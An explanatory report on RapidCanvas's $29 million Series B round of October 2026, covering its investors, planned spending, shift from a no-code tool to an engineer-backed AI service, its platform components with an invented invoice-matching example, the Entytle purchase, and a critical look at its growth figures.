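# RapidCanvas's $29 million Series B funding round of October 2026

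## The funding round: amount, investors and planned spending

RapidCanvas, based in Austin, Texas, builds custom AI applications for mid-sized and large businesses and runs them for a subscription. Rahul Pangam, the chief executive, and Uttam Phalnikar started the company in 2021. On 16 October 2026, RapidCanvas announced that it had raised $29 million from six investment firms. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *RapidCanvas raises $29M to build and run AI apps for enterprises* that Vertex Ventures SEA & India led the round ("SEA" stands for Southeast Asia) and that Hitachi Ventures joined it. Both are new shareholders. Accel, Peak XV Partners, Valley Capital Partners and Titanium Ventures, which already held shares, invested again. RapidCanvas has now raised $52.5 million in total.

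The deal is a Series B, which is usually a company's third sizeable sale of shares. Venture capital firms buy minority stakes in young private companies in stages, hoping to sell the stakes later for much more. A seed round typically pays for a first product, a Series A for finding out whether customers will buy it, and a Series B for expanding a business that already has customers. In each round, the lead investor negotiates the terms with the company and usually puts in the largest amount, while the other investors mostly accept those terms.

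Nearly everything public about this deal comes from RapidCanvas itself. The company issued a press release through GlobeNewswire on 16 October, and the trade press worked from it. Deutscher (2026) linked to the release in *RapidCanvas raises $29M to develop custom AI applications for enterprises*, and most other coverage repeats the same figures and the same remarks from Pangam. The exception is *RapidCanvas raises $29M to build custom AI* by Metinko (2026), who spoke to Pangam for Axios and published on 15 October, a day before the announcement.

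### How the total adds up

RapidCanvas raised the $52.5 million in three rounds over a little more than two and a half years. VCCircle's *Peak XV-backed RapidCanvas raises Series B funding led by Vertex Ventures* (2026) gives the dates and amounts. The names of the seed investors come from Gupta's *AI Platform RapidCanvas Secures USD 7.5 Mn Funding Led by Accel*, and those of the Series A investors come from Entrepreneur India's *RapidCanvas Raises USD 16 Mn to Accelerate AI Innovation in Business Operations*.

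| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Other investors | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | March 2024 | $7.5 million | Accel | Valley Capital Partners | $7.5 million |
| Series A | December 2024 | $16 million | Peak XV Partners | Accel, Valley Capital Partners, Titanium Ventures | $23.5 million |
| Series B | October 2026 | $29 million | Vertex Ventures SEA & India | Hitachi Ventures, Accel, Peak XV Partners, Valley Capital Partners, Titanium Ventures | $52.5 million |

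The figures add up, and the $23.5 million subtotal for the two earlier rounds matches what Entrepreneur India reported in 2024. The Series B raised more than those two rounds combined. The total is the amount RapidCanvas has raised since it started, not the amount it has now, and it has presumably spent a good part of the first $23.5 million.

A different investor led each round, and none of the firms in the table has dropped out after joining. Both facts count mildly in the company's favour. A new lead investor had to agree to the price, so the existing owners did not set it alone. Returning investors have usually seen the company's accounts, so their decision to invest again is some evidence that the company is doing well. But they also have a stake to protect, since declining to take part in a later round would send a bad signal about the shares they already own.

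### The two new investors

Vertex Ventures SEA & India belongs to a family of venture firms with roots in Temasek, the Singapore government's investment company. According to the investor database Altss, the Vertex funds share a brand, but each raises its own capital and works independently in its own region. On its website, Vertex Ventures SEA & India describes itself as an early-stage investor in companies in Southeast Asia and India, with no preferred industry. According to INSEAD's *Vertex Ventures SEA & India Named VC Winner (2023 BAFG Awards)*, the firm backs startups seeking their first round of institutional money. Its past investments include Grab, the Singapore ride-hailing and delivery company, and FirstCry, an Indian retailer of baby products.

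Fund V, the firm's most recent fund with a public closing, raised $541 million, according to Baker McKenzie (2023), the law firm that advised on it. That total includes $50 million in a separate vehicle that invests alongside the main fund in startups led by women. Fund IV closed at $305 million in 2019, according to Private Equity Wire's *Vertex Ventures holds final close of Fund V at $541m*. siliconindia's *Vertex Ventures Southeast Asia & India has raised $541 million* gives Fund V's target as $450 million and lists Japan Investment Corporation, the International Finance Corporation (the World Bank's arm for private business) and DEG, a German development finance institution, among the investors. Sovereign wealth funds, companies and family offices also invested. A good deal of the lead investor's capital is therefore public or semi-public.

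Altss found no announcement of a newer Vertex fund in the preceding 24 months, so Fund V is the probable source of the RapidCanvas investment, although neither firm has named the fund. The investment is small for Vertex, since even the whole $29 million round would equal only about 5% of Fund V. Altss, citing Vertex, put the firm's total assets under management in 2026 at $1.5 billion.

India probably explains this investor's interest in RapidCanvas, which otherwise looks like an odd choice because it has its head office in Texas and had already raised two rounds of institutional money. The company sells from Austin, but its investors know it at least partly as an Indian engineering business. Most of its employees work in India, according to Rediff's *RapidCanvas Secures $29 Million Series B Funding Led By Vertex Ventures* (2026), a report from the Press Trust of India news agency. Peak XV,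 which led the previous round, specialises in India and Southeast Asia. Radhika Ananth, who spoke for Hitachi Ventures about the deal, is that firm's head of India, according to Salivio's *RapidCanvas raises USD $29 million in Series B round* (2026).

Hitachi Ventures is a corporate venture firm, which invests an operating company's money. Hitachi (2025) listed Hitachi, Ltd., the Japanese industrial group, as the only investor in the firm's current fund, HV Fund IV. The $400 million fund was scheduled to start on 1 April 2025 and brought Hitachi's total commitment to corporate venture investing to $1 billion, up from $150 million in 2019. Axios (2025) reported the same fund size and described the fund as the largest of the firm's four. The firm is based in Munich and has offices in Palo Alto and Boston.

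Fund IV covers data centres, distributed energy systems, the "future of work" and industrial AI, as well as more speculative fields such as quantum technology, nuclear fusion and space. RapidCanvas, which has manufacturers among its customers, fits best under industrial AI. A Series B is slightly late for Hitachi Ventures. Gayathri Radhakrishnan, a partner at the firm, called Series A rounds "still the sweet spot" in Kowatek's *Hitachi Ventures raises $400M fund*, a repost of a TechCrunch story from February 2025.

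Corporate investors often want more than a financial return. Hitachi Ventures looks for companies that are strategically relevant to its parent, and by February 2025 about half of the 38 companies it held had begun working with Hitachi's business units. RapidCanvas could gain Hitachi as a large customer, or reach other industrial customers through it. Salivio, who gave the fullest account of the October announcement, mentioned no such arrangement.

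### The four returning investors

Accel has taken part in all three rounds and led the first. It is one of the older Silicon Valley venture firms and manages money for institutions such as endowments and pension funds. It invests in the United States, Europe and India, often early in a company's life. Another of its 2026 investments is in a field close to RapidCanvas's. Kahn (2026) reported in July that Accel had joined a $30 million Series A for Arrakis, a seven-month-old startup in London and Paris that wants to bring AI agents (language models that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps) to aerospace, energy, logistics and manufacturing companies. Accel had also led Arrakis's previous round.

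Of the six investors, Peak XV Partners is by far the largest in the region. It was formerly the India and Southeast Asia arm of the American venture firm Sequoia Capital. In a company description that the travel-rewards startup HeyMax reproduced in a January 2026 announcement, Peak XV says it has about $9 billion in capital across 13 funds and has backed more than 400 companies, with 33 stock-market listings. Whatever its share of the $29 million round, the commitment is small relative to its capital.

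Titanium Ventures began in 2011 as Telstra Ventures, the investment arm of Australia's largest telecoms company, and has operated independently since 2018. When it changed its name in June 2024, it said that it managed almost US$1 billion for more than 50 investors and had invested in 99 companies, mostly in AI, digital services and software. Telstra still supplied a large part of the capital at that point. Capital Brief's *Telstra to exit venture capital fund rebranded as Titanium Ventures* reported that Telstra was looking to sell its stakes, which were 62.5% of the firm's second fund and 50% of its third, according to Telstra's annual report. Such a sale changes who owns the fund without taking money out of the companies in which it has invested.

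Titanium also offers to help its companies find customers. It says this programme had brought them more than US$580 million in revenue by 2024, through 20 partners that resell or recommend their products. This help could be worth more to RapidCanvas than Titanium's investment, since RapidCanvas sells to the kind of businesses such partners reach.

Valley Capital Partners is the smallest of the six and the hardest to describe with confidence. On its profile on Wellfound, a recruitment site, the firm says it is based in Menlo Park, California, and has ten people or fewer. It invests at the earliest stages, in AI, business software, security and technical infrastructure. According to Startup Intros, an investor directory and a weaker source, the firm makes only eight to twelve main investments per fund and gets some of its money from technology investors. If that is right, RapidCanvas matters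 a good deal more to Valley Capital Partners than to Accel or Peak XV, and the firm's presence in all three rounds fits with a practice of backing few companies and continuing to fund them.

### Planned spending

RapidCanvas has said it will spend the money on hiring, partnerships and product development, but it has not said how much will go to each.

RapidCanvas plans to hire for its "go-to-market" teams (sales, marketing and related staff) and to add field AI engineers, its name for engineers who work with a client to build and run its applications. Other companies in the industry usually call them forward-deployed engineers. RapidCanvas intends to add them in the United States, Brazil and India, and Rediff reported that it will expand its Indian workforce more generally.

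The partnerships are with private equity firms and advisers. A private equity firm buys companies, or controlling stakes in them, and tries to make them more profitable before selling them. Many of these companies are mid-sized, and RapidCanvas targets businesses with annual revenue between $100 million and $10 billion, according to Bacudo (2026), in *RapidCanvas raises USD $29 million in Series B round*. One relationship with a private equity firm can therefore give RapidCanvas access to a dozen potential clients whose owner is already pressing them to cut costs. Advisers can also recommend a supplier to the companies they advise. RapidCanvas has not named the firms.

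Product development covers three parts of the company's software, and VCCircle reported a specific aim for each:

- The Enterprise Context Engine stores a client's definitions, rules and working practices so that AI applications can consult them. RapidCanvas plans to deepen what it can do.
- The Visual Development Canvas is a tool for assembling applications from existing code and new parts. The money will go into a larger library of reusable components, which RapidCanvas calls skills.
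- The Operational Harness tests, monitors and governs applications, and the company wants to strengthen its governance features.

Hiring more engineers lets RapidCanvas take on more clients, but its wage bill rises with the client list. Better software is supposed to let each engineer look after more clients. RapidCanvas has not published how it will split the $29 million between hiring and software, though the split would be a good indication of the kind of business it expects to become. The company can also revise the plans it announced if circumstances change.

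### Where the accounts differ

The only substantive disagreement among the sources is over who led the round. The summary line of Metinko's Axios article names two leaders, Vertex Ventures and Accel, while Stanciuc, Deutscher, Salivio, Bacudo, VCCircle and Rediff name only Vertex. Most of those six drew on the same press release, so their agreement is worth little more than a single source. RapidCanvas's own statement, which Rediff quoted directly, settles the matter. It describes the funding as "led by Vertex Ventures SEA & India" and does not mention Accel as co-leader. Piyush Kharbanda, a general partner at Vertex, also spoke of his firm leading the round in remarks that Salivio reported.

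Vertex was therefore the sole lead investor, at least formally. Axios may have made a mistake, perhaps by confusing this round with the seed round, which Accel led. Its account may also reflect something Pangam said about the size of Accel's contribution, since an existing shareholder can invest a large sum without leading. Nobody has published the individual amounts.

Metinko also wrote that RapidCanvas had raised "nearly" $29 million, while the company announced $29 million, a difference that is almost certainly due to rounding. The headline of the same Axios article gives $29 million, and such a small shortfall would barely change the $52.5 million total. Indian reports put the round at Rs 275 crore (2.75 billion rupees), which is the same amount at roughly 95 rupees to the dollar.

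Reports also differ on the upper limit of annual revenue for the company's target customers. Deutscher put it at $1 billion, while Salivio, Bacudo and VCCircle all put it at $10 billion, which is probably the company's figure.

### What RapidCanvas did not disclose

Stanciuc reported that RapidCanvas shared neither its revenue nor its valuation, the price that a round puts on the whole company. If investors pay $10 million for a tenth of a business, its "post-money" valuation, which includes the new cash, is $100 million, and its value before the investment was $90 million. The valuation is the most important missing number because without it, an outsider cannot tell how much of the company the founders and earlier shareholders gave up for the $29 million, or whether the share price has risen since December 2024. A startup can raise more money than before at a lower price per share, so the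 growing size of the rounds does not show that the share price rose.

RapidCanvas said its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its active subscriptions, had grown eightfold in six quarters, but it did not disclose the starting or ending figure.

How much each investor contributed is also unknown. Vertex probably invested the most, since lead investors usually do, but the other five could have split the rest in almost any way.

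Pangam told Metinko that RapidCanvas could look to raise a Series C by late 2027. That would be a little over a year after the Series B, compared with 22 months between the Series A and the Series B. The shorter gap suggests that Pangam expects to spend quickly, or to have enough growth by then to interest new investors. Startups generally try to raise money well before they run out, so the date is only a loose guide to how long the $29 million will last.

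## How the company developed and how its service works

RapidCanvas started with a software tool that let business staff build AI models themselves. It now sells a managed AI service, in which its own engineers build the models. The change took about two and a half years, and the company's press releases and its investors' descriptions record most of it.

### The founders and the first product

Pangam and Phalnikar (now the chief technology officer) had already built a company together, Simility, which made AI software for managing risk. According to RapidCanvas (2024), the press release for the Series A, PayPal bought Simility and later used the technology to detect fraud across its worldwide operations. The release doesn't give the date or price of the sale. It also doesn't name Simility's investors, so it leaves open whether any of RapidCanvas's shareholders had backed the founders before.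 Their record clearly mattered to the newest lead investor, Vertex, whose partner Kharbanda praised a team that had "built and scaled this playbook before", as Bacudo reported. The two businesses are only loosely similar, since Simility sold one kind of product for one kind of problem, while RapidCanvas builds something different for each client.

RapidCanvas worked out of public view until March 2024, when it announced its seed round and a product called AutoAI. To forecast next month's demand for a spare part, a data scientist has to clean the sales records, choose variables, train and compare several statistical models, and put the best one to use. AutoAI automates all these steps, up to a finished dashboard or small application, according to RapidCanvas's summary of its offerings. One early customer, the car-parts maker MTE-Thomson, used the software to replace the spreadsheets behind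 its demand forecasts, according to DBTA's *RapidCanvas Launches Accessible BI Focused AI Accelerator*.

RapidCanvas promoted AutoAI as a tool that customers could use without relying on specialists. According to Pulse 2.0's *RapidCanvas*, early customers had prototypes within days and working systems within a month "without writing a single line of code". RapidCanvas said AutoAI differed from other low-code and no-code tools because those still needed some custom software. The company had around 20 to 30 customers at the time, according to one article in its list of press coverage, though that count seems to include technology partners such as Amazon Web Services and Google. It planned to spend the seed money on sales staff to win customers and on research and development to keep them.

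### The Series A and the turn to AI agents

Nine months later, in December 2024, RapidCanvas issued a release promoting AI agents, with no mention of AutoAI. The agents ran on large language models and could prepare data and write code in place of data scientists and engineers. RapidCanvas said they could handle up to 70% of coding tasks, or up to 75% according to the release's opening lines, but cited no measurement for either figure. It said people would still have to do the rest, such as designing the system and testing hypotheses. By its account, one or two expert engineers would then be enough for a job to which a traditional firm might assign ten.

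RapidCanvas named this model "Service-as-Software", a reversal of "software as a service", the usual term for software that customers rent over the internet. A software company normally charges for a tool and leaves the work to the customer's staff. RapidCanvas wanted to charge for the finished work, so it based its market estimate on the salaries of the world's software engineers and data scientists. There are about 30 million of them, earning nearly $1 trillion in total, and RapidCanvas estimated that agents could do 70% of their tasks. This is a very generous way to size a market, because an agent's ability to do a task doesn't mean that a customer will pay RapidCanvas for it.

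The $16 million from this round was mainly for growth. AIM Research's *RapidCanvas Secured $16 Million to Simplify AI for Businesses Everywhere* reports that the money was for expanding the sales and commercial teams, and Entrepreneur India reported that the company also wanted to extend its products and international reach.

At this stage, RapidCanvas and its investors treated outside experts as an expense that the software would remove. An early company profile, Peak XV's *RapidCanvas*, promised custom AI without "hefty investments in professional services or in-house talent". Professional services are the consulting and engineering work that suppliers usually bill on top of a software licence. The profile is undated, but its claims about speed and cost match those in the December 2024 release almost word for word. Harshjit Sethi, the Peak XV managing director who led the investment, similarly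 argued in the release that companies without data scientists either relied on outside consultants or dropped their projects.

Even so, RapidCanvas already described a "hybrid approach" in which human experts checked the agents' work at important points. It did not make clear whether those experts would mostly be its own employees or the client's.

### Engineers become part of the subscription

RapidCanvas gave its own staff a prominent place in its offer in August 2025, when it presented a two-day workshop at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas. RapidCanvas's *From Strategy to Action in 2-days* (2025) describes the offer as a software platform combined with "expert-in-the-loop services". The company still contrasted itself with consultants, but its criticism was now that their work ended with recommendations, while RapidCanvas would stay and build what it had recommended.

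In January 2026, when RapidCanvas (2026) announced a partnership with the advisory firm TresVista, it still described its platform as a mix of AI agents and no-code or low-code tools. By October 2026 its pitch centred on the field engineers, who Stanciuc reported begin by learning how a client works. A newer profile, Peak XV's *RapidCanvas*, drops the line about professional services and presents "domain experts" as half of the product.

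RapidCanvas offers a flat monthly fee that includes its experts' work, with "no professional services line" behind the licence, according to its pricing page, *AI, tailored for your business needs*. Clients still avoid a separate bill for services, as the 2024 pitch promised, but they now pay for those services through the subscription. If a project takes twice as long as planned, RapidCanvas bears the cost.

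None of these documents gives a reason for the change. In October 2026, RapidCanvas made a case for its current service, telling Bacudo's readers that many mid-sized companies have an AI budget and pressure from senior management to use it, but lack the staff to implement software tools and do not want a large consulting project. Pangam also argued that "vibe coding", in which people create software by describing it to an AI model, has made it easy to start, but that putting the result into reliable daily use remains hard. Both arguments could explain why a company would move from selling a tool to selling a service, but any seller of such a service would make them.

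Deutscher reported that clients with technical staff can still use RapidCanvas's tools to build software on their own, at no charge beyond the subscription.

### The workshop and the contract

A new client normally starts with a free half-hour call and then the two-day workshop. According to RapidCanvas's *Expert-led 2-Day Workshop*, the company's specialists spend the first day interviewing managers, mapping how work moves through the business and looking for bottlenecks. RapidCanvas says in an article on these workshops that the interviews should also get the managers to agree on their most important goals. On the second day, the specialists test possible uses for AI, check whether the client's data and systems can support them, and draw up a plan. The client then receives a report, a proposal, a phased schedule and a ranked list of uses with an estimated return for each.

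Enersí, a Mexican gas distributor, took part in 2025. In less than four weeks, it began installing an AI system for its contact centre and delivery logistics, according to RapidCanvas.

The workshop is both analysis and a sales event. RapidCanvas aims it at chief executives, finance chiefs and others who can approve a purchase, and credits its full cost towards a subscription. The people who estimate each project's return also hope to build the project, and RapidCanvas does not explain on the workshop page how they make their estimates.

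Clients subscribe for a year and pay monthly. The price depends on the number of users but not on the number of applications the client runs. Each client gets a named account leader, a data scientist and a solution architect (an engineer who plans how a system's parts fit together), plus training and support. RapidCanvas promises no cancellation penalties and mentions "outcome-based guarantees", but its pricing page lists neither prices nor the terms of those guarantees. Clients can also buy through the online marketplaces of Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. According to RapidCanvas's *No lock-in at data, model, or cloud*, clients that have committed to spending a set amount with either cloud provider can count the subscription towards it. This makes RapidCanvas easier to afford for a business with an unused commitment.

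Two important terms are missing from these pages. The first is how much of the engineers' time the fee covers. Individual contracts presumably set a limit, because a client with few users and many ideas could be expensive for RapidCanvas to serve under a flat fee with unlimited applications. The second is what happens to a running application when the subscription ends. The client owns its applications from the first day and can read the code. RapidCanvas also says that it does not tie clients to one database, language model or cloud provider, but it does not say the same about its own platform.

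### From a first use to a running application

RapidCanvas's engineers start with a use of AI that should bring benefits quickly. Once the client is satisfied with it, the engineers move on to other uses. The company's home page, *Lead with Enterprise AI solutions designed, owned, and governed by you*, describes the work in between.

The engineers first record the information the chosen task uses, its rules and exceptions, and the judgements that experienced employees make without consulting a manual. RapidCanvas considers this the most important step and says most of its competitors put too little into it. The engineers then take existing modules from a library, add whatever else the task needs, and test the result. After launch, they monitor the application and adjust it. They reuse what they recorded about the business when they build the next application.

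The result can be an agent that works on a schedule or on request, a service that the client's other software calls automatically, or an application with screens for employees. RapidCanvas can host it or install it in the client's cloud account. The result can also write to the client's main business systems, such as its ERP system (enterprise resource planning software, which records orders, stock and accounts). Testing is more important in that case, because mistakes end up in the client's records.

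Three pieces of software support this work. RapidCanvas's product pages explain fairly clearly what each one stores and displays, but give much less information about how well any of them performs.

### The Enterprise Context Engine

A general-purpose language model has no information about what a particular company means by "active customer" or "late delivery". The Enterprise Context Engine supplies those meanings, which makes the underlying model less likely to go wrong, as Deutscher explained. RapidCanvas's *The Enterprise Context Engine* lists four kinds of stored knowledge:

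- Entity mappings define the things the business deals with, such as customers, products and contracts, and record how they are connected.
- Business definitions fix the meaning of terms and measures such as revenue, risk or churn (the rate at which customers leave).
- Decision logic contains the rules and criteria that the company uses to make decisions.
- Accepted patterns are approaches and results that the company has already approved.

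AI agents find some of this material by searching the client's existing systems for rules and patterns. Employees enter the rest, along with corrections. Automated checks and human review then determine what goes into the store. The engine takes in scheduled updates from databases and business software, and it can also look up current information when an application needs it. This lookup resembles retrieval-augmented generation, a common technique in which software finds relevant documents and passes them to a language model with the question.

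Since September 2026, the engine has also drawn on Slack messages and Google Drive files, according to the release notes in RapidCanvas's *Unify your data and unlock what's possible*. This addition is sensible because many working rules exist only in old messages, but it is also risky because chats contain many decisions that people later reversed.

The client's records stay where they are, and RapidCanvas's software reads them through connectors. When a client uses the data platform Snowflake, the software also runs large calculations inside it. The engine stores the definitions and rules separately for each client.

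It also keeps old versions. If a company changes its credit limit for new customers in June and an auditor asks about a decision from May, an employee should be able to find the rule in force then and the data behind the decision. RapidCanvas says this works for every output.

People help check new material before it enters the store and can change what is already there. The engine sends a question to an employee when its information about a task is incomplete or contradictory. RapidCanvas says the software does not fill such gaps silently.

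That last claim needs the most caution. RapidCanvas sums it up as "It knows when it doesn't know", but does not explain on the product page how the engine detects a gap or how often it misses one. Contradictions are the easy case because software can compare two documents that give different discount limits. If both documents contain the same outdated limit, there is no conflict to detect, and nothing obvious would prompt the engine to ask anybody. The page also lacks criteria for when an automated check is enough to admit a new rule and when a person has to approve it.

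The first application can go live before the store is complete. Engineers record the definitions and rules that the current task needs, then add more with each new application. RapidCanvas concludes that a client's second application costs less than its first. That is plausible if the two share a lot, such as suppliers or products, but less so if the first concerns invoices and the second machine breakdowns. The company gives no cost figures for either case.

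### The Visual Development Canvas

The Visual Development Canvas shows an application as a diagram of connected steps, so people who do not write code can follow the flow of data. The underlying program is ordinary code, which engineers can edit in VS Code, a widely used code editor, with an AI coding agent alongside.

According to Deutscher, the modules in RapidCanvas's skills library cover common jobs such as logging users in, processing documents and detecting security vulnerabilities. The company says it built the library from code and experience across more than 200 live deployments, and that the library provides over 60% of a new application before custom work begins.

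Some skills seem closer to written instructions than to finished modules. In a demonstration in RapidCanvas's *Build it once. It runs on its own*, the coding agent read fourteen files about the client's business, then loaded two skills, one about the platform and one about reconciling invoices, before it drafted a plan. RapidCanvas says such skills record how to solve a given kind of problem.

RapidCanvas says that each client owns its applications from the first day and that it never shares one client's data, definitions or decision rules with another. It also says that code from earlier deployments went into the library. Both can be true if RapidCanvas reuses only generic parts, such as a login screen. But the most valuable skills in the library would presumably be specific ones, like the one for reconciling invoices, and the product pages do not explain which parts of a client's application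 the company reuses.

The same demonstration is the most detailed public view of how the tool works. RapidCanvas's *To design it, just describe it* starts the demonstration with a one-sentence request for an invoice reconciliation system based on the company's own business context. The agent responds with a four-part plan. First, the system would read from two existing products, SAP (an ERP system) and Kofax (which extracts data from documents), without changing anything in them. Six processing steps would follow, then a service to deliver the results, with access rights that depend on a person's role. The last part would be a worklist for clerks, a mobile screen for approvals and a dashboard for managers. The agent then creates the project files and notes beside each of the six steps which business rule it implements.

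Experts review the plan and can change it before the agent builds anything. Once the application is ready, the person who built it can launch it from the same screen and set it to run daily or weekly. The tool records every run, including failures.

The demonstration shows that the parts exist and work together, but it is weak evidence of speed or ease. RapidCanvas ran it in a demonstration account for what appears to be a made-up food company, and the one-sentence request worked because fourteen files of business knowledge were already in place. With a real client, writing those files is the mapping work that RapidCanvas considers the most important step.

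The captions also identify the coding agent as Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic. RapidCanvas says on its home page that every supplier offers the same models and that knowledge of the client's business makes the difference. The company's own contribution is therefore the stored context, the library and the people.

### The Operational Harness

Deutscher reported that the Operational Harness evaluates each use of an application before launch against reliability criteria specific to the task. For an application that summarises documents, for example, it can check how closely the summaries agree with the originals.

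Criteria have to be specific because a language model can fail in ways that ordinary software tests miss. For example, it can write a fluent, well-organised summary that is correct except for one invented date, and a general test of whether the program runs would not catch the mistake.

*Govern as you go*, a RapidCanvas product page, gives the most detail on monitoring and control. It describes the same functions as the Operational Harness but does not use that name. An administrator can see how often each part of a service receives requests, how many requests fail and how long the slowest take. The page's example is an invoice service with nine parts and no failures. In the slowest part, 95% of requests finish within 993 milliseconds. Logs show who created or changed an application and when. Clients can put every change through the same code review that their own engineers use and track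 the cost of each application.

These functions are useful, and RapidCanvas shows them on screen, but they track whether a service is running, not whether its answers are right. If an application matches an invoice to the wrong order in half a second, the monitoring screen still records a fast, successful request.

RapidCanvas says it continuously evaluates AI results "against expected outcomes" and catches problems early, but the page does not explain who decides the expected outcomes, how many cases the software checks or what score an application needs before launch. RapidCanvas also says its platform writes and runs tests automatically. These tests help with simple errors, but if an agent misreads a rule and then writes the test for it, the test may well contain the same misreading. This is presumably why the company has experts approve the outputs.

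RapidCanvas says it has passed a SOC 2 Type II audit every year since 2023. In this type of audit, an independent firm examines a company's security controls over a period of months. The audits are good evidence about how RapidCanvas protects data, but they do not cover the accuracy of its applications.

### An illustration: matching invoices

The following example is invented, including the company and all the numbers. It follows one application through the three components.

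A pump manufacturer receives 1,000 supplier invoices a month. Before paying each one, a clerk compares it with the purchase order and the warehouse's record of what arrived. The work is slow and repetitive, and the savings are easy to count, so invoice checking goes first on the workshop's list.

RapidCanvas's engineers sit with the clerks and write down what they do. The Enterprise Context Engine then holds an entity mapping (three supplier numbers in the ERP system belong to the same steel company), a business definition ("received" means that the goods have passed inspection, not that the lorry has arrived), a piece of decision logic (clerks accept price differences of up to 2%) and an accepted pattern (how the clerks have always dealt with part deliveries). The engine also finds that the limit is 2% in the finance manual but 3% in the ERP system's settings. It refers the contradiction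 to the finance manager, who confirms 2%, and stores the answer as a new, dated version.

In the Visual Development Canvas, an engineer asks for an invoice-matching application. The agent reads the stored rules, loads the modules for reading documents and logging users in, and proposes a sequence of steps. The engineer notices that the plan compares prices before converting units. The steel company bills by the tonne while the purchase orders count pieces, so every steel invoice would have failed. The engineer swaps the two steps and approves the plan.

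Before launch, the engineers use the Operational Harness to run the application on 1,000 old invoices that clerks have already settled. They have agreed with the finance manager that the application must clear at least 700 invoices without help and wrongly approve no more than two. On the first run it clears 810 but approves six that the clerks had rejected, all involving credit notes. The engineers add a rule that sends credit notes to a clerk. On the second run the application clears 790 and wrongly approves one, so it passes. The rule has reduced automatic approvals by 20 and errors by five, which the finance manager thinks is a good trade.

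Some months after launch, a large supplier changes the layout of its invoices. The application can no longer read the order numbers reliably, and the share of invoices it passes to clerks rises from 21% to 35%. Response times and failure rates stay normal, so general monitoring does not detect the problem. The engineers notice it only because they also track a measure specific to this task. They fix the document reader and then start on the next application, which looks for duplicate payments and uses the same supplier records.

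### The purchase of Entytle

By mid-November 2026, a banner on RapidCanvas's home page announced that the company had acquired Entytle. The banner links to a separate announcement, and the home page itself does not include the date, price or other terms. Stanciuc, Deutscher and Bacudo do not mention Entytle in their reports on the funding round, the last of which appeared on 28 October, so the deal may have become public after that date.

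It is also unclear whether the Series B paid for the purchase. RapidCanvas did not include acquisitions in the spending plans it announced in October. It could also have paid in its own shares, which would have used little or none of the $29 million.

Entytle sells software to manufacturers of industrial equipment. These manufacturers often earn a good part of their income from spare parts and servicing after the original sale, but they tend to lose track of which customers have which machines. The records are scattered across ERP systems, engineering databases, service software and spreadsheets. According to Entytle's *Stop leaking 25-50% of your Aftermarket Revenue to competitors*, its platform combines them into one view of the "installed base", meaning all the machines customers still use. The company also sells consulting, including cleaning up clients' parts catalogues and machine records.

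Entytle is an established business with its own AI products. Entytle (2022) announced a partnership with Documoto to connect customer data with technical drawings, so that sales staff could prepare quotes for spare parts more easily. Entytle (2025) introduced an AI agent to prepare these quotes, its third agent based on generative AI. Both announcements were issued from Austin, where RapidCanvas has its head office.

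RapidCanvas now offers Aftermarket Intelligence, "powered by Entytle", which uses records of machines, parts and service calls to find new sales. The product seems to fit the existing business well, because RapidCanvas already sells to manufacturers and linking a machine to its owner, parts and service history across several databases is the same kind of work as the entity mapping in the Enterprise Context Engine. The purchase also gives RapidCanvas a product designed for a whole industry, in addition to the applications its engineers build for individual clients.

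In November, the customers listed on RapidCanvas's home page included several companies that make, sell or service industrial equipment, such as GEA, Marlen, Cooper Machinery Services and Milton CAT. The page did not show whether any of them came with Entytle, so the list is a poor guide to how many clients RapidCanvas won by itself.

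## Growth, usage and customer results reported by the company

RapidCanvas reported four figures in its October 2026 announcement: the growth of its annual recurring revenue (ARR), the number of businesses using its applications, the number of decisions those applications had made, and the share of customers running several applications. Its website also has customer stories, ratings from review sites, and claims about speed and cost. Readers can check some of these numbers against each other.

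### Recurring revenue

RapidCanvas says its annual recurring revenue grew eightfold in six quarters, an average of about 41% a quarter, or fourfold a year. The period began around the spring of 2025, a few months after the Series A.

This is fast growth, but the size of the business is unclear without a starting figure. ARR could have risen from $0.5 million to $4 million, for example, or from $3 million to $24 million. With 75 customers, the average subscription would be about $53,000 a year in the first case and $320,000 in the second, and investors would value the two companies very differently.

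The reports also differ on whether the growth was in ARR, as VCCircle and most others wrote, or in "annualized revenue", as Deutscher wrote. Annualized revenue usually means a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, and unlike ARR it can include one-off fees. RapidCanvas has not published its definition, so it is unclear whether the company counts paid trials or signed contracts that have not yet started.

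Part of the growth may come from customers paying more. RapidCanvas had around 20 to 30 customers in March 2024. If at least 20 businesses were paying when the six quarters began a year later, the number of customers has roughly quadrupled at most, and the average customer must pay about twice as much as before. Existing customers may have added users, which raises their fee. New customers may also be paying for a service that includes engineers, while earlier ones paid mainly for a tool. This would produce the same growth figure even if existing customers spent no more than before.

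The purchase of Entytle will make RapidCanvas's later figures harder to interpret, because any ARR the company announces from now on will presumably include Entytle's subscriptions.

### Customers and usage

Bacudo reported the company's claim that more than 75 enterprises have used applications built on its platform so far this year. Deutscher described them as all the clients for which the company has built software so far. Neither description is a count of current subscribers, and Bacudo's would include businesses that stopped using the applications during the year.

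Those applications made 1.4 million "AI-led decisions" in the same period. That is a modest average of about 65 a day for each of 75 customers over the 289 days to 16 October. RapidCanvas says one client's finance application handles more than 7,000 supplier emails a month, or about 230 a day. A maintenance model that scored 1,000 machines every morning would make 1,000 decisions a day, even if no one acted on them.

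RapidCanvas reports on its home page that its applications recorded 1.4 million "user actions" in 2026. This differs from a count of decisions, because software can approve an invoice without any user action, and a manager who opens a dashboard and filters it by region may take two actions without making a decision. The company does not define either term, so the figure suggests that people use the applications but gives little information about how much they rely on them.

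The last of the four figures is the most useful. More than 40% of customers run several AI uses in production, meaning in daily work, so fewer than 60% have one or none. This is not necessarily a bad result, because a company growing this fast has many recent customers who have not had time to add a second use. Kharbanda, the Vertex partner, cited customers' expansion into new uses as proof of demand. Sethi of Peak XV had said much the same about the first customers in December 2024. Both had a stake in the company's reputation, but both had probably seen figures that outsiders have not.

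A better test would count how many of the customers who signed more than a year ago renewed and how many added a use. RapidCanvas has published neither number, and its claim of more than 200 live deployments is not a substitute. If all 200 belonged to the same 75 customers, and 45 of those had at most one each, the other 30 would average at least five each. That is possible, but the total may well include former customers.

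### Speed and cost

RapidCanvas's efficiency claims since 2024 do not fit together well. In a December 2024 release, it promised custom AI ten times faster and at 80% lower cost than "traditional custom solutions", and said its agents could handle up to 70% of coding tasks. In October 2026, according to Deutscher, it said its toolkit automates about 60% of the work of building an AI application.

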